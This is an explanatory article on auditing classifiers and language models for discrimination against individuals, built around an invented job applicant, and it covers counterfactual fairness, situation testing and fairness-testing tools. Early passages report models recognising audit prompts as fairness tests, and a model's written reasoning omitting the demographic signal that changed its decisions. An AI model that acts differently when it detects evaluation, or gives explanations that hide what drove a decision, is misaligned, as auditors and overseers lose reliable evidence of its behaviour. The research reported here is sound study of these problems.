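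If Dana had applied through such a model, the auditor would have to submit each version of her CV several times. Suppose she passes in 3 of 10 runs with the gap and 7 of 10 without it. If the ten passes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, a difference at least this large in the same direction would appear about 9% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gap lowers her chance of passing, and more runs would help. Repeated runs also let the auditor estimate the change in that chance, instead of checking only whether a single decision flips.

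### When the audit itself affects the answer

A language model's decisions may depend on how an auditor asks for them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical cases that differed only in the name. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points.

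The models declared a tie every time when all four candidates in a ranking had the same record, and did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To make the purpose less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed candidates of different quality and balanced the names across the records. The models then mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of answers, and the rankings still showed no significant effect of race. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

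To test whether the method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to the medical rankings. The method estimated an added effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish effects of 0.10 or less from zero. A test of different wording also produced a false alarm, in which Black names appeared to do worse because they had been on weaker applications. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications, as an auditor of a single case does from the start.

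A short, artificial prompt may also hide a bias that appears in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs and instructions not to discriminate. With little other context, there was almost no difference between groups. When the prompt also described a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. These models are older than the ones in the 2026 study, so the results don't contradict each other. An auditor should still use the employer's actual prompt wherever possible.

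A model's written reasons can omit a demographic signal that changed its decision, so asking for them can't replace rescoring every CV, though it would be easier. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Signals other than names

A name is a convenient but imprecise feature to change. It can suggest nationality, social class or age as well as race, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) and several of the audits point out. Removing the name also leaves many other clues to race. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, models favoured otherwise anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black college. This could reflect the college's reputation, but some evidence suggests that the models were inferring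 race. The researchers located a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White names, and moving it to a neutral midpoint also reduced the effect of the college.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues studied proxies for ethnicity and gender in Singapore, using 18 models and 4,100 CVs without names. They wrote 100 CVs and made versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. The models usually ranked Chinese men highest and tended to rank Indian and Malay applicants lowest.

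A robotics club might indicate a useful skill, so some of this could reflect merit. To check, the researchers changed only the languages listed on the CV, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tested.

The size of the effect depends on the baseline and the measure. Tan and colleagues compared each CV with a version that had no section for additional information. In direct comparisons, the models' overall win rates for the fuller CVs differed from 50% by about 10 percentage points on average. The difference between the demographic groups with the highest and lowest win rates averaged about 6.5 points. Part of the 10-point figure may be a reaction to the missing section, so the difference between groups is more relevant to discrimination. Tan and colleagues also counted how often a CV got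 the top score for its job. This measure can make small differences look large, because a CV that scores one point below the others counts as a miss.

*Beyond the Name*, by Chen and Xiao (2026), used a more tightly controlled set of 620 Australian CVs, all listing English as the only language. Nine open-weight models predicted each applicant's background from activities and interests, and the predictions matched the intended background about 76% of the time. Accuracy was 100% with the most obvious clues and ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest, depending on the model.

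Recognizing an applicant's background had little effect on the scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. When the researchers prohibited ties in direct comparisons, the models mostly chose whichever CV came first, though the selection ratio of 0.39 seemed to show severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. Forced choices and CV order don't explain the results from Singapore, where the models could declare ties and saw each pair in both orders.

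If an auditor asks a language model to write the altered CVs, the model may also make the applicant sound more or less qualified while changing the demographic signal. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, suggests first writing a neutral CV with set qualifications, then adding only one signal to each copy. It also recommends using different families of models to write and score the CVs, in case a model gives higher scores to writing in its own style. For someone like Dana, it's safer to start with her real CV and change only the lines that reveal the gap.

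## Estimating what would have happened to the person in another group

Removing the gap from Dana's record does not change the rest of it, including her 8 years of experience. But if belonging to B also kept her from working for part of that time, her experience reflects her group too, and an auditor who counts experience as merit will miss this effect.

*Mutatis Mutandis* illustrates the problem using the example of a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and neither gets tenure, so comparing them suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and according to research on academic careers, parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If it reduced hers by about six papers, a better comparison might be Vincent, who has 18 and gets tenure. The paper calls Mike a comparator "with all else equal" and Vincent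 one "with the appropriate adjustments being made", but it doesn't claim that Vincent is always the right choice.

To find Dana's Vincent, an auditor has to say which features group membership affects, and by how much.

### From a causal graph to a verdict

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the invented employer's graph, experience, the test result and the gap each have an arrow to the decision, and anyone who knows the scoring rule can confirm these arrows. It is much harder to establish whether arrows also run from the group to experience or to the gap.

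Structural equations add the amounts. Let B be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A, and suppose that membership costs everyone in B one year of experience:

experience = e − B

test result = t

Here e and t are background factors, which stand for everything else that determines a person's experience and test result. The group does not affect them. Kusner and colleagues use such equations to calculate a person's result in the other group, in three steps:

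1. Infer the background factors from the person's record. Dana belongs to B and has 8 years of experience and a test result of 8, so e = 9 and t = 8.
2. Change the group, which here means setting B to 0.
3. Recompute the features and then the decision. Dana now has 9 years of experience. If she still has the gap, she scores 45 + 24 − 8 = 61 and passes.

Other graphs give her other scores.

| What membership in B affected | Dana's experience in A | Gap in A | Score in A | Decision in A | Is her actual rejection counterfactually fair? |
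|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither experience nor the gap | 8 | yes | 56 | rejected | yes |
| Experience, by one year | 9 | yes | 61 | accepted | no |
| Experience, by one year, and the gap | 9 | no | 69 | accepted | no |

Erin would score 38, 43 or 51 under the same assumptions, so her rejection is counterfactually fair in every case. Frank's pass may not be counterfactually fair, because if membership in B reduces experience by a year, he would have had 7 years in B and failed with 59 points.

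A person's record does not always determine the background factors. Suppose each person has a background factor g, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and has a gap if g is below 0.2 in A or below 0.6 in B. This matches the actual rates of 20% and 60%. Dana is in B and has a gap, so her g is below 0.6, and there is a one-in-three chance that it is also below 0.2. If membership affected only the gap, she would score 64 in A with probability 2/3 and 56 with probability 1/3. Her chance of passing would be 2/3 in A but is 0 in B, so the rejection is unfair.

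Some descriptions of counterfactual fairness leave out the third step. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that should stay the same if the applicant's race or gender differed, "provided all other attributes remain constant". This is right only if the group affects none of those other attributes, as in the table's first row. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the group does not affect.

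### Using the group label to make a rule fair

A classifier that ignores group membership can violate counterfactual fairness, and using group membership can correct this. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also buy more red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race removes the overcharge, because it subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race.

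The invented employer could similarly give every member of B 5 extra points. If membership in B reduces experience by exactly one year and affects nothing else, this correction makes the score independent of group, and Dana would have 61 points in either group. However, the employer would have to use the group label openly, and the correction would be wrong if membership actually reduced experience by two years or not at all.

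Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Their causal model had an unobserved factor, "knowledge", that affected all three and was independent of race and sex. Predictions based only on estimated knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, slightly higher than the 0.873 for a model that used every feature and the 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The model that left out race and sex was still unfair, because its predictions shifted when the researchers changed students' race in the causal model. But the researchers assumed for this check that the causal model was true, so they couldn't use it to tell whether the fair predictions relied on a mistake in that model.

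*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than demographic parity, a much simpler group criterion, because each implies the other after at most a trivial modification. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects this claim. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under certain conditions, for instance when a classifier uses only background factors that are independent of the person's group and are determined exactly by the person's group and features.

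In the hiring example, a decision procedure can meet either criterion while failing the other. If group membership affects neither experience nor gaps, the employer's rule is counterfactually fair to all 200 applicants, although the disparate impact ratio is 0.60. Something else, such as family background, would then have to explain why gaps are more common in B. The lottery for B's rejected applicants brought the ratio to 1, but under the same assumption it is not counterfactually fair, because Dana's 29% chance would have been 0 in A.

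### Fair and unfair pathways

Under counterfactual fairness, a person's group may not affect the decision by any route, which may be too strict. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hiring for a physically demanding job. Sex might affect the decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through physical strength. Rejecting women because they might have children is discriminatory, but the job does require strength.

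A path-specific effect is the group's influence along only the routes someone has judged unfair. To calculate it, we change the group for those routes and leave the features on the other routes as they are. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) uses this idea in a criterion that requires a decision system to disregard the group's effect along unfair routes but allows it to keep the effect along fair ones. Kusner and colleagues apply a similar version to the Berkeley admissions case. If women freely chose the more competitive departments, the resulting lower admission rate is acceptable, but any direct effect of sex on admission is not.

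Suppose membership in B gave Dana her gap and reduced her experience by a year. If only the route through the gap is unfair, her score for comparison is 64. If only the route through experience is unfair, it is 61. She passes either way, so the auditor doesn't have to decide which route is unfair. Erin, by contrast, reaches 60 only if both routes are unfair, even if membership gave her the gap and reduced her experience by three years.

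### When an average effect of zero hides harm

Unfair effects are easier to estimate for a population than for one person, so some methods only require the average effect to be zero. That average can hide unfair effects on individuals. Suppose that belonging to B makes 10 people fail who would otherwise pass, and makes another 10 pass who would otherwise fail. The average effect is zero, but 20 people got a different decision because of their group.

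Chikahara and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability of individual unfairness, or PIU. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person's decision changes when the group changes along the unfair routes. Estimating it directly would require knowing both results for the same person, and we only ever see one. But it has an upper limit that depends only on the overall pass rates, p with the group set to A along the unfair routes and q with it set to B:

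PIU ≤ 2 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two results would differ if they were statistically independent. The theorem holds regardless of how the results are related, so it doesn't require structural equations, but it does require a causal graph and a way to estimate both pass rates from data. An unobserved common cause can make the pass rates impossible to estimate, although the researchers offer an extension for some such cases.

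The limit can be very loose. Of the 100 members of B, 30 pass with the gap deduction and 38 pass without it. Because we know the scoring rule, we can tell that the decision changes for 8 of them, a share of 0.08, but the formula gives a limit of 0.90. Simple counting gives a tighter limit of 0.68, since at most 30 + 38 = 68 people could pass in one case and fail in the other.

The limit approaches zero only if nearly everybody passes or nearly everybody fails. If the pass rates are equal, a limit of 0.10 requires both rates to be below 2.6% or above 97.4%. Chikahara and colleagues present this as the source of their guarantee, because people who all get the same decision can't suffer from an unfair difference. This is also a serious drawback for an employer that wants to choose among applicants.

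Their penalty reduced accuracy in the experiments. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 83.2% with no fairness constraint, 81.2% with a limit on the average effect alone, and 75.2% with their penalty. About three-quarters of people in Adult are below the income line, so predicting a low income for everybody would have been about as accurate as using the penalty. On German credit data, accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the equations and could calculate the PIU itself, it was close to zero with their method but well above zero when they limited only the average effect.

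### Pairing people without a causal model

*FlipTest* matches people with counterparts in the other group without needing a causal model. It looks for the way of pairing everyone that gives the smallest total distance between partners. It then lists two kinds of "flipset": people who failed but whose counterparts passed, and people who passed but whose counterparts failed.

With exact one-to-one pairing, the difference in size between the two flipsets always equals the difference in passes. In the hiring example it is 50 − 30 = 20, whichever distance the auditor chooses. The auditor learns something new from the size of each flipset and from who is in it. If 25 members of B failed while their counterparts passed, and 5 passed while their counterparts failed, the auditor can look for what the 25 have in common.

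Dana's result may be arbitrary. In the table of her nearest neighbours, another member of B also has 8 years of experience, a test result of 8 and a gap. Frank is the only member of A with the same experience and test result, and he can be a counterpart for only one of them. The other might be matched with someone who passed with 61 points or someone who failed with 51.

The researchers found that exact pairings changed drastically with the sample, so they used a neural network to generate approximate counterparts. This method treats people with identical records alike but adds its own errors. When they paired two samples from the same distribution, they got flipsets of 167 and 148 people, whereas a perfect method with unlimited data would find no flips.

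They also tested the classifier that Lipton and colleagues had criticized for favouring long hair. It hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men, so it looked fair to both. But 715 rejected women had male counterparts who were hired, and 1,215 hired women had male counterparts who were rejected. The 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern, because these two groups differ in size by 500 while the difference in hires was about 300.

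On the law school data, the researchers compared their pairing with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues used. A classifier predicted who would finish in the top half of the class. The causal model identified 811 people whose prediction would improve if they were in the other group, and the pairing identified 835. Neither method found anyone whose prediction would get worse. The two sets of people had similar characteristics overall, but similar totals don't mean that both methods identified the same people.

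Pairing also adjusts for every difference between the groups, including differences that group membership didn't cause and differences that matter for the job. The researchers therefore treat a flip as a reason to investigate.

### Counterfactual situation testing

A verdict based on one estimated counterpart comes without a margin of error. Ordinary situation testing uses several neighbours from each group, but chooses them all by their closeness to the person's actual record. *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, which José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri first published in 2023 and extended in 2025, combines the two approaches. It compares the k members of the disadvantaged group nearest to the person's actual record with the k members of the advantaged group nearest to the person's counterfactual record. People within each group of neighbours are similar, but the two groups may differ from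 each other. Álvarez and Ruggieri call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they take from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann.

The test statistic is the same difference in rejection rates as in the ordinary test:

Δp = r_B − r_A

where r_B and r_A are the shares rejected among the neighbours in B and in A. The experiments set the tolerance for Δp at 0. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level if Δp still exceeds the tolerance after subtracting

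1.645 × √{[r_B(1 − r_B) + r_A(1 − r_A)] / k}

Dana's four neighbours in B are the same as before, and the employer rejected three of them. Suppose her counterfactual has 9 years of experience and a test result of 8, and the four members of A nearest to it all passed. Then Δp is 0.75, compared with 0.50 in the ordinary test, and its lower limit is 0.39.

With so few neighbours, this limit is too optimistic. If we shuffled the three rejections at random among the eight people, all three would land in B 7% of the time, which is not significant at 5%. The formula is useless when everyone in one group is rejected and everyone in the other is accepted, because the margin of error is then zero. In the paper's results, one woman's interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 with 15 neighbours on each side, plus herself and her counterfactual. The paper mentions exact methods for small samples as an alternative,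 and an auditor should use them.

### Results on simulated loans

The first experiment in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* used 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded 225,000 dollars. This rule didn't use sex, but the simulation lowered women's salaries and balances. The reported approval figures of 13.5% for women and 40% for men must be shares of all applicants, because they add up to the overall approval rate of 53.5%. This means the bank approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men.

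The table shows how many women each method flagged.

| Method | k = 15 | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 342 | 534 |
| Counterfactual fairness (the woman failed but her counterfactual passed) | 376 | 376 | 376 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, counting the woman and her counterfactual as neighbours | 420 | 453 | 557 |

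At k = 15, the new method flagged all 55 women that the ordinary test found, and 233 more. For those 233, the bank had rejected an average of 92% of the neighbouring women and 99% of the men with similar finances, so the ordinary test found nothing. But it had rejected only 5% of the men near the women's counterfactuals. The difference between the two tests' results therefore comes entirely from the causal model. Here the researchers knew that the model was right because they had used it to create the data.

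The counts rise with k because larger neighbourhoods include less similar people. As k grows, Δp approaches the overall difference between the groups' rejection rates, and the test stops being specific to the individual. With a tolerance of 0, one extra rejection is also enough to flag a case. At k = 15, 272 of the 288 cases were statistically significant, but that figure includes no correction for testing 1,712 women.

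### Finding discrimination where counterfactual fairness holds

Counterfactual fairness compares a single pair of results, so it can hold for someone whose neighbours had very different results. Erin may be an example. Her counterfactual has one more year of experience and no gap, and would score 51, so she fails in both groups. Everyone near her actual record fails too. But one applicant from A with 8 years of experience, a test result of 7 and no gap passed with 61 points, and he differs from her counterfactual by only two years of experience. If he is among its four nearest neighbours and the other three failed, Δp is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the test flags Erin, though the result isn't significant.

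*Counterfactual Situation Testing* presents such findings as an advantage, because a single comparison may not represent how a classifier treats similar people. In the loan experiment, 44 of the 420 women flagged at k = 15 had no violation of counterfactual fairness. Their groups of neighbouring men, which included the counterfactuals, contained no rejections, so every counterfactual got a loan. The bank had also approved all 44 women, since rejecting any of them would have counted as a violation.

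These women were close enough to the cut-off that some similar women fell below it, while men near their counterfactuals did not. This is useful information about the bank's rule, but none of the 44 had been rejected. An auditor handling complaints should therefore report the person's own result and counterfactual result separately from Δp.

### Several protected attributes at once

A person may belong to more than one protected group. The 2025 version distinguishes multiple discrimination from intersectional discrimination. For multiple discrimination, the test must find discrimination against a non-white woman both as a woman and as a non-white person. For intersectional discrimination, the test treats non-white women as one group and compares them with everyone else. According to the 2025 version, European Union law recognizes only multiple discrimination.

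The researchers used the law school data again, with an invented admission rule based on grades and LSAT scores that accepted 2.3% of applicants. They took the causal model from Kusner and colleagues. With k = 15, the methods flagged the following numbers of people.

| Method | By race | By sex | By race and by sex, separately | Non-white women as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 33 | 77 | 5 | 14 |
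| Counterfactual fairness | 231 | 56 | 5 | 113 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 78 | 8 | 130 |

The causal model made a large difference for race and almost none for sex. Kusner and colleagues had also found that sex had very little effect on grades and test scores in these data.

The contrast between 8 and 130 supports legal scholars' warning that separate tests can miss discrimination against people in two groups. But it isn't evidence that race and sex combined to produce a special disadvantage here. For the women whom only the intersectional test flagged, the average rejection rates were 96% and 94% in the comparison by sex, a negligible difference, and 93% and 23% in the comparison by race. Most of these women therefore seem to have a strong claim based on race alone, and the separate tests left them out because the women also had to show a disadvantage based on sex. According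 to the paper, lawyers often advise such complainants to rely on the dominant attribute.

### Choosing a model that nobody can verify

Loftus and colleagues noted that some causal models disagree about a person but can't be told apart using data. In Dana's case, the earlier equations used one measure of proneness, g, for both groups, and under them she had a two-in-three chance of having no gap in A. Suppose instead that the people most likely to have a gap in A are the least likely to have one in B, so that gaps occur in A when g is above 0.8 and in B when it is below 0.6. The rates are still 20% and 60%, but Dana would certainly have had no gap in A.

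Kusner and colleagues accept that data can't settle disagreements over which causal model is right. Silva uses this to explain why a rule that satisfies parity isn't guaranteed to be counterfactually fair: a critic can pick a causal model that fits the data but under which the rule is unfair. An employer accused of discrimination could likewise pick a model that fits the data and under which its rule is fair.

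Kusner and colleagues reply that a causal model is a conjecture, which people should test as far as possible and revise when new data contradict it. When several models remain plausible, a designer can require the classifier to be approximately fair under all of them, and an auditor can report a range. By Zatz's reasoning, group membership caused at least 40 of the 60 gaps in B, so the average chance that these 60 people would have no gap in A is between two-thirds and 1, whichever equations the auditor uses. Dana's own chance could be lower if the auditor learns something about her that makes a gap in A more likely.

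We can also work backwards from the decision. Dana is 4 points short, which is equivalent to 0.8 years of experience. Even if her gap had nothing to do with her group, she would have passed in group A if belonging to her own group had reduced her experience by about ten months. Her employment history might support or undermine that figure, and both sides can argue about it without agreeing on a complete set of equations.

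*Counterfactual Situation Testing* instead relies on experts and the people affected agreeing on a causal model before anyone runs the test. Nobody has to claim that it is the one true model. Agreement may be hard to reach once there is a complaint, because the model largely determines who wins. The paper acknowledges that testing a setting already known to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". If sex lowers women's earnings in the model, and the bank rewards high earnings, the test will usually flag somebody. The paper answers that a flag is only initial evidence, and the bank may still be able to justify using salary.

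### Can race or sex be a cause?

A deeper objection is that it makes no sense to change someone's race or sex and keep the rest of the person. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On this view, if a society expects women to interrupt their careers, that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman there, and an interrupted career may not be an effect of being a woman. A causal graph with one node for sex and others for its "effects" then wrongly separates them, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects loses its moral importance.

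Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For instance, experiments that randomize the names on job applications change the race an employer perceives.

Álvarez and Ruggieri also reply to the critics. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, they agree that discrimination tests should do better than changing the group and leaving everything else the same, though they don't call that comparison wrong. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, they point out that a properly specified causal model changes the other features too. This answers the complaint about unrealistic comparisons, but not the claim that sex and its supposed effects are inseparable, since the model still has to represent the group as a separate variable with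 arrows leading out of it.

Even someone who accepts race and sex as causes has to decide what changing a person's group involves. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. If Dana had only appeared to be a member of A when she applied, she would still have 56 points. If she had belonged to A since starting work, she might have 69. If she had belonged to A from birth, her schooling and her test result might also have been different, although every calculation so far has left that result at 8.

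## Checking a whole classifier for unfair individual decisions

Dana's complaint is about one decision, but a regulator may want to know whether a classifier could treat anyone unfairly, including people who haven't applied yet. An auditor can search for examples of unfair decisions, estimate how serious the problem is across a population, or try to prove that the classifier never makes them.

### Searching for unfair pairs

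Software engineers treat unfair decisions as a kind of bug and write programs that generate test cases to find them. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) call the target an "individual discriminatory instance", a record whose prediction changes when only a protected feature changes. In their example, a model predicts that a 23-year-old doesn't earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, but reverses its prediction when the age on the record is changed to 33. This is a decision flip, except that the record need not belong to a real person.

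Themis, an early tool, tries random records, according to the review in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Aequitas, another early tool, also starts at random, but once it finds a discriminatory record, it makes small changes to that record to look for more nearby.

Later tools use the model's gradient, which shows how small changes in the features affect the output. ADF follows the gradient towards the decision boundary, where changing a protected feature is most likely to change the decision. In some regions the gradient is almost zero and can't guide the search, so NeuronFair targets biased neurons inside the network instead. Both tools need access to the model's internals, whereas ExpGA needs only the outputs. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising records.

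*MAFT* (2024) also works from outputs alone, by estimating the gradient from them. Its main search has four steps:

1. Sort the existing records into clusters of similar ones, and pick starting records from different clusters.
2. For each starting record, create every version that differs only in the protected features, and run the classifier on all of them.
3. If any version gets a different decision, save the record and move on to the next one.
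4. Otherwise, change the record slightly and return to step 2, until a pair turns up or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

A second phase looks for more pairs close to the saved records.

The invented employer's rule ignores the group label, so suppose the auditor treats the gap as protected and starts this search from Erin's record. She scores 38 with the gap and 46 without it, and fails either way. A year of experience adds more points than a test point does, so the search adds one year at a time. With three more years, the two versions score 53 and 61 and get different decisions, so the search has found a pair. This pair matches two real applicants, both among Dana's nearest neighbours in the earlier table.

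A random search would also do well on such a simple rule. If experience runs from 0 to 20 years and test results from 0 to 10, both in whole numbers, there are 231 combinations. The gap decides the outcome for 18 of them, so a random search would find an unfair pair about once in 13 attempts. Guided searches help more when a classifier has many features and unfair pairs are rare.

Du and Chen compared six generators, including ADF, NeuronFair and ExpGA, with and without their own addition, CausalFT. CausalFT estimates from the data which unprotected feature the protected one influences most. In the Adult income data, for example, marital status interacts strongly with age when age is the protected feature. CausalFT starts with two records that can differ in both features and keeps both fixed while the generator changes the others. Finally, it pairs the records again so that each reported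 pair differs only in the protected feature.

The study made 1,296 comparisons across eight data sets, four types of model and three fairness measures. CausalFT improved the results in 93% of them, found up to 420 more discriminatory records, and took at most about 270 seconds longer. In 64% of comparisons, it also beat a method that chose the extra feature by correlation, and in another 34% the two had similar results. An error in the causal graph would waste effort but not produce false pairs, because the graph only guides the search and the final pairing applies the original definition.

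*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that software companies rarely use these tools in everyday work.

### Why a count of pairs is not a rate

The 18 combinations in the hiring example are 7.8% of all possible combinations, but the gap decided the outcome for 11 (14%) of the 80 real applicants who had one. The percentages differ because applicants are not spread evenly over the possible combinations. For example, one of the 18 combinations is 12 years of experience and a test result of 0, and there may be no such applicant.

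The count and the share also depend on how the employer records the features. If test results had one decimal place, the 18 combinations would become 162, although the rule would be as fair as before. If the form allowed up to 40 years of experience, the count would stay at 18, but the share would fall to 4%.

This problem is far worse in real data sets. Du and Chen count 45,222 usable records in the Adult data set but 4.81 billion possible ones, so about one in 100,000 possible records describes a real person. Another of their data sets has 284,556 records and about 4 quadrillion possible ones.

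A search also looks where unfair pairs are most likely. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a small neural network trained on Adult and found that 87.7% of the records their search generated were discriminatory. This percentage measures how well the search works, and the rate among real people could be much lower.

Akash and colleagues suggest ranking the records by severity, which is more useful than counting them. They measure severity by running a record through the model with many combinations of protected features and counting how many different bands of five percentage points the scores fall into. In the same network, the search found 2,245 discriminatory records on average, but only about four of them reached the maximum of 19 bands. A developer would do well to look at those first, because their predicted probability could be almost anything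 depending on the protected features.

A generated record can contradict itself. For example, a test might change the sex on a record from the Adult dataset to female but leave the relationship as "husband". *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore changes the protected feature and the features that depend on it together. The tool LIMI uses a generative neural network to produce more natural records.

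To estimate a rate, the auditor should draw real people at random and rescore each one, as in an audit of decision flips. Even then, finding no flips among 200 people would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.5%. It also wouldn't show how much small changes in other features could affect the model's treatment of people.

### Estimating unfairness across a population

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, combined a gradient search with a statistical test. The auditor starts with a random sample of people whose true outcomes are on record. For each person, the auditor calculates the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. The search then looks for a similar record on which the model does worse, by trying to maximize

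loss(new record) − λ × dist(new record, original record)²

The true outcome stays the same throughout. The penalty λ keeps the new record close to the original under the auditor's similarity metric, and changes that the metric ignores cost nothing. The result for each person is a ratio:

loss ratio = loss at the new record / loss at the original record

It is 1 if the search finds nothing worse. The auditor averages the ratios over n people and subtracts a margin for chance:

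T = mean ratio − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n

T is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the mean ratio in the population. If T is above a chosen tolerance, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. Maity and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.25, the reciprocal of the four-fifths threshold in the four-fifths rule. That rule compares the selection rates of groups, so it gives 1.25 no legal authority in this test.

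The method needs a score that changes smoothly, so this example uses the earlier version of the employer's rule, in which the chance of passing rises steadily from 0 at 40 points to 1 at 80. Dana's chance is 0.40 and Frank's is 0.60. Suppose both would do the job well, gaps don't affect the metric, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of passing. Frank's loss is 0.51. Adding a gap to his record raises the loss to 0.92, so his ratio is 1.79. Dana already has a gap, so her ratio is 1 if the search changes nothing else.

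If half the people in a sample had a ratio of 1.79 and the other half had 1, the mean would be 1.40. With 100 people, T would be 1.33, so the auditor would reject fairness. With 16 people, T would be 1.23, so the same mean would not be enough to reject it.

Frank, whom the rule favoured, has the high ratio because his record is the one the search can make worse. The test can therefore show that gaps affect the model's accuracy, but it doesn't identify the people who lost out. It also averages over everyone in the sample, so a few extreme cases may not affect the verdict.

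The search stops after a fixed number of steps and may miss the worst similar record. In large samples, stopping early doesn't increase the risk of wrongly flagging a fair model as unfair, but it can let an unfair one pass. Maity and colleagues used 500 steps in their main experiment and found that much shorter searches failed to detect the unfair models.

That experiment used Adult, with race and sex removed from the inputs. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict race and sex from the other features, then defined a metric that gave no weight to the combinations of features those classifiers relied on. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. The average odds difference is the mean of the differences between women and men in true positive and false positive rates, so 0 is ideal.

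| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average odds difference by sex | T | Fairness rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.817 | −0.151 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 times |
| Race and sex directions removed from the data | 0.825 | −0.147 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Group fairness constraint | 0.800 | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR, a method for individual fairness | 0.765 | −0.074 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

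The group constraint almost eliminated the difference between the sexes, but it made the individual measure worse than the ordinary network's. On the COMPAS data it improved the individual measure slightly, though the test still rejected the model every time. SenSR passed every test on Adult but was the least accurate. Its success is less impressive because the researchers trained it on a metric they had derived in the same way as the auditor's.

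A slightly wrong metric can change the test's result. In a simulation with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the researchers tilted the metric by 5 and then 10 degrees, which slightly mixed the two features. The test still favoured models that ignored the irrelevant feature, but it began to reject models that relied heavily on the relevant one.

The method also requires the model's gradients, so Maity and colleagues recommend it mainly for investigators inside a company.

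### Estimating a group rate instead

An auditor can check demographic parity by estimating two acceptance rates from the classifier's decisions alone, without a similarity metric or gradients. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many decisions this takes when each query to the model is costly.

Their auditor queries the model about one randomly chosen person at a time. After each answer, the auditor calculates the logarithm of a ratio: how well the data fit a difference above the tolerance, divided by how well they fit a difference within it. The auditor stops and reports a violation if this value reaches 2.77, or compliance if it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the people run out, the audit is inconclusive.

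The table shows results for one neural network on each of two income data sets, with a tolerance of 0.05 and 20 runs per row. ACS contains US census survey data from California. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so its audit uses only people with a high income.

| Data and measure | Actual difference | Average number of queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
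| ACS, demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
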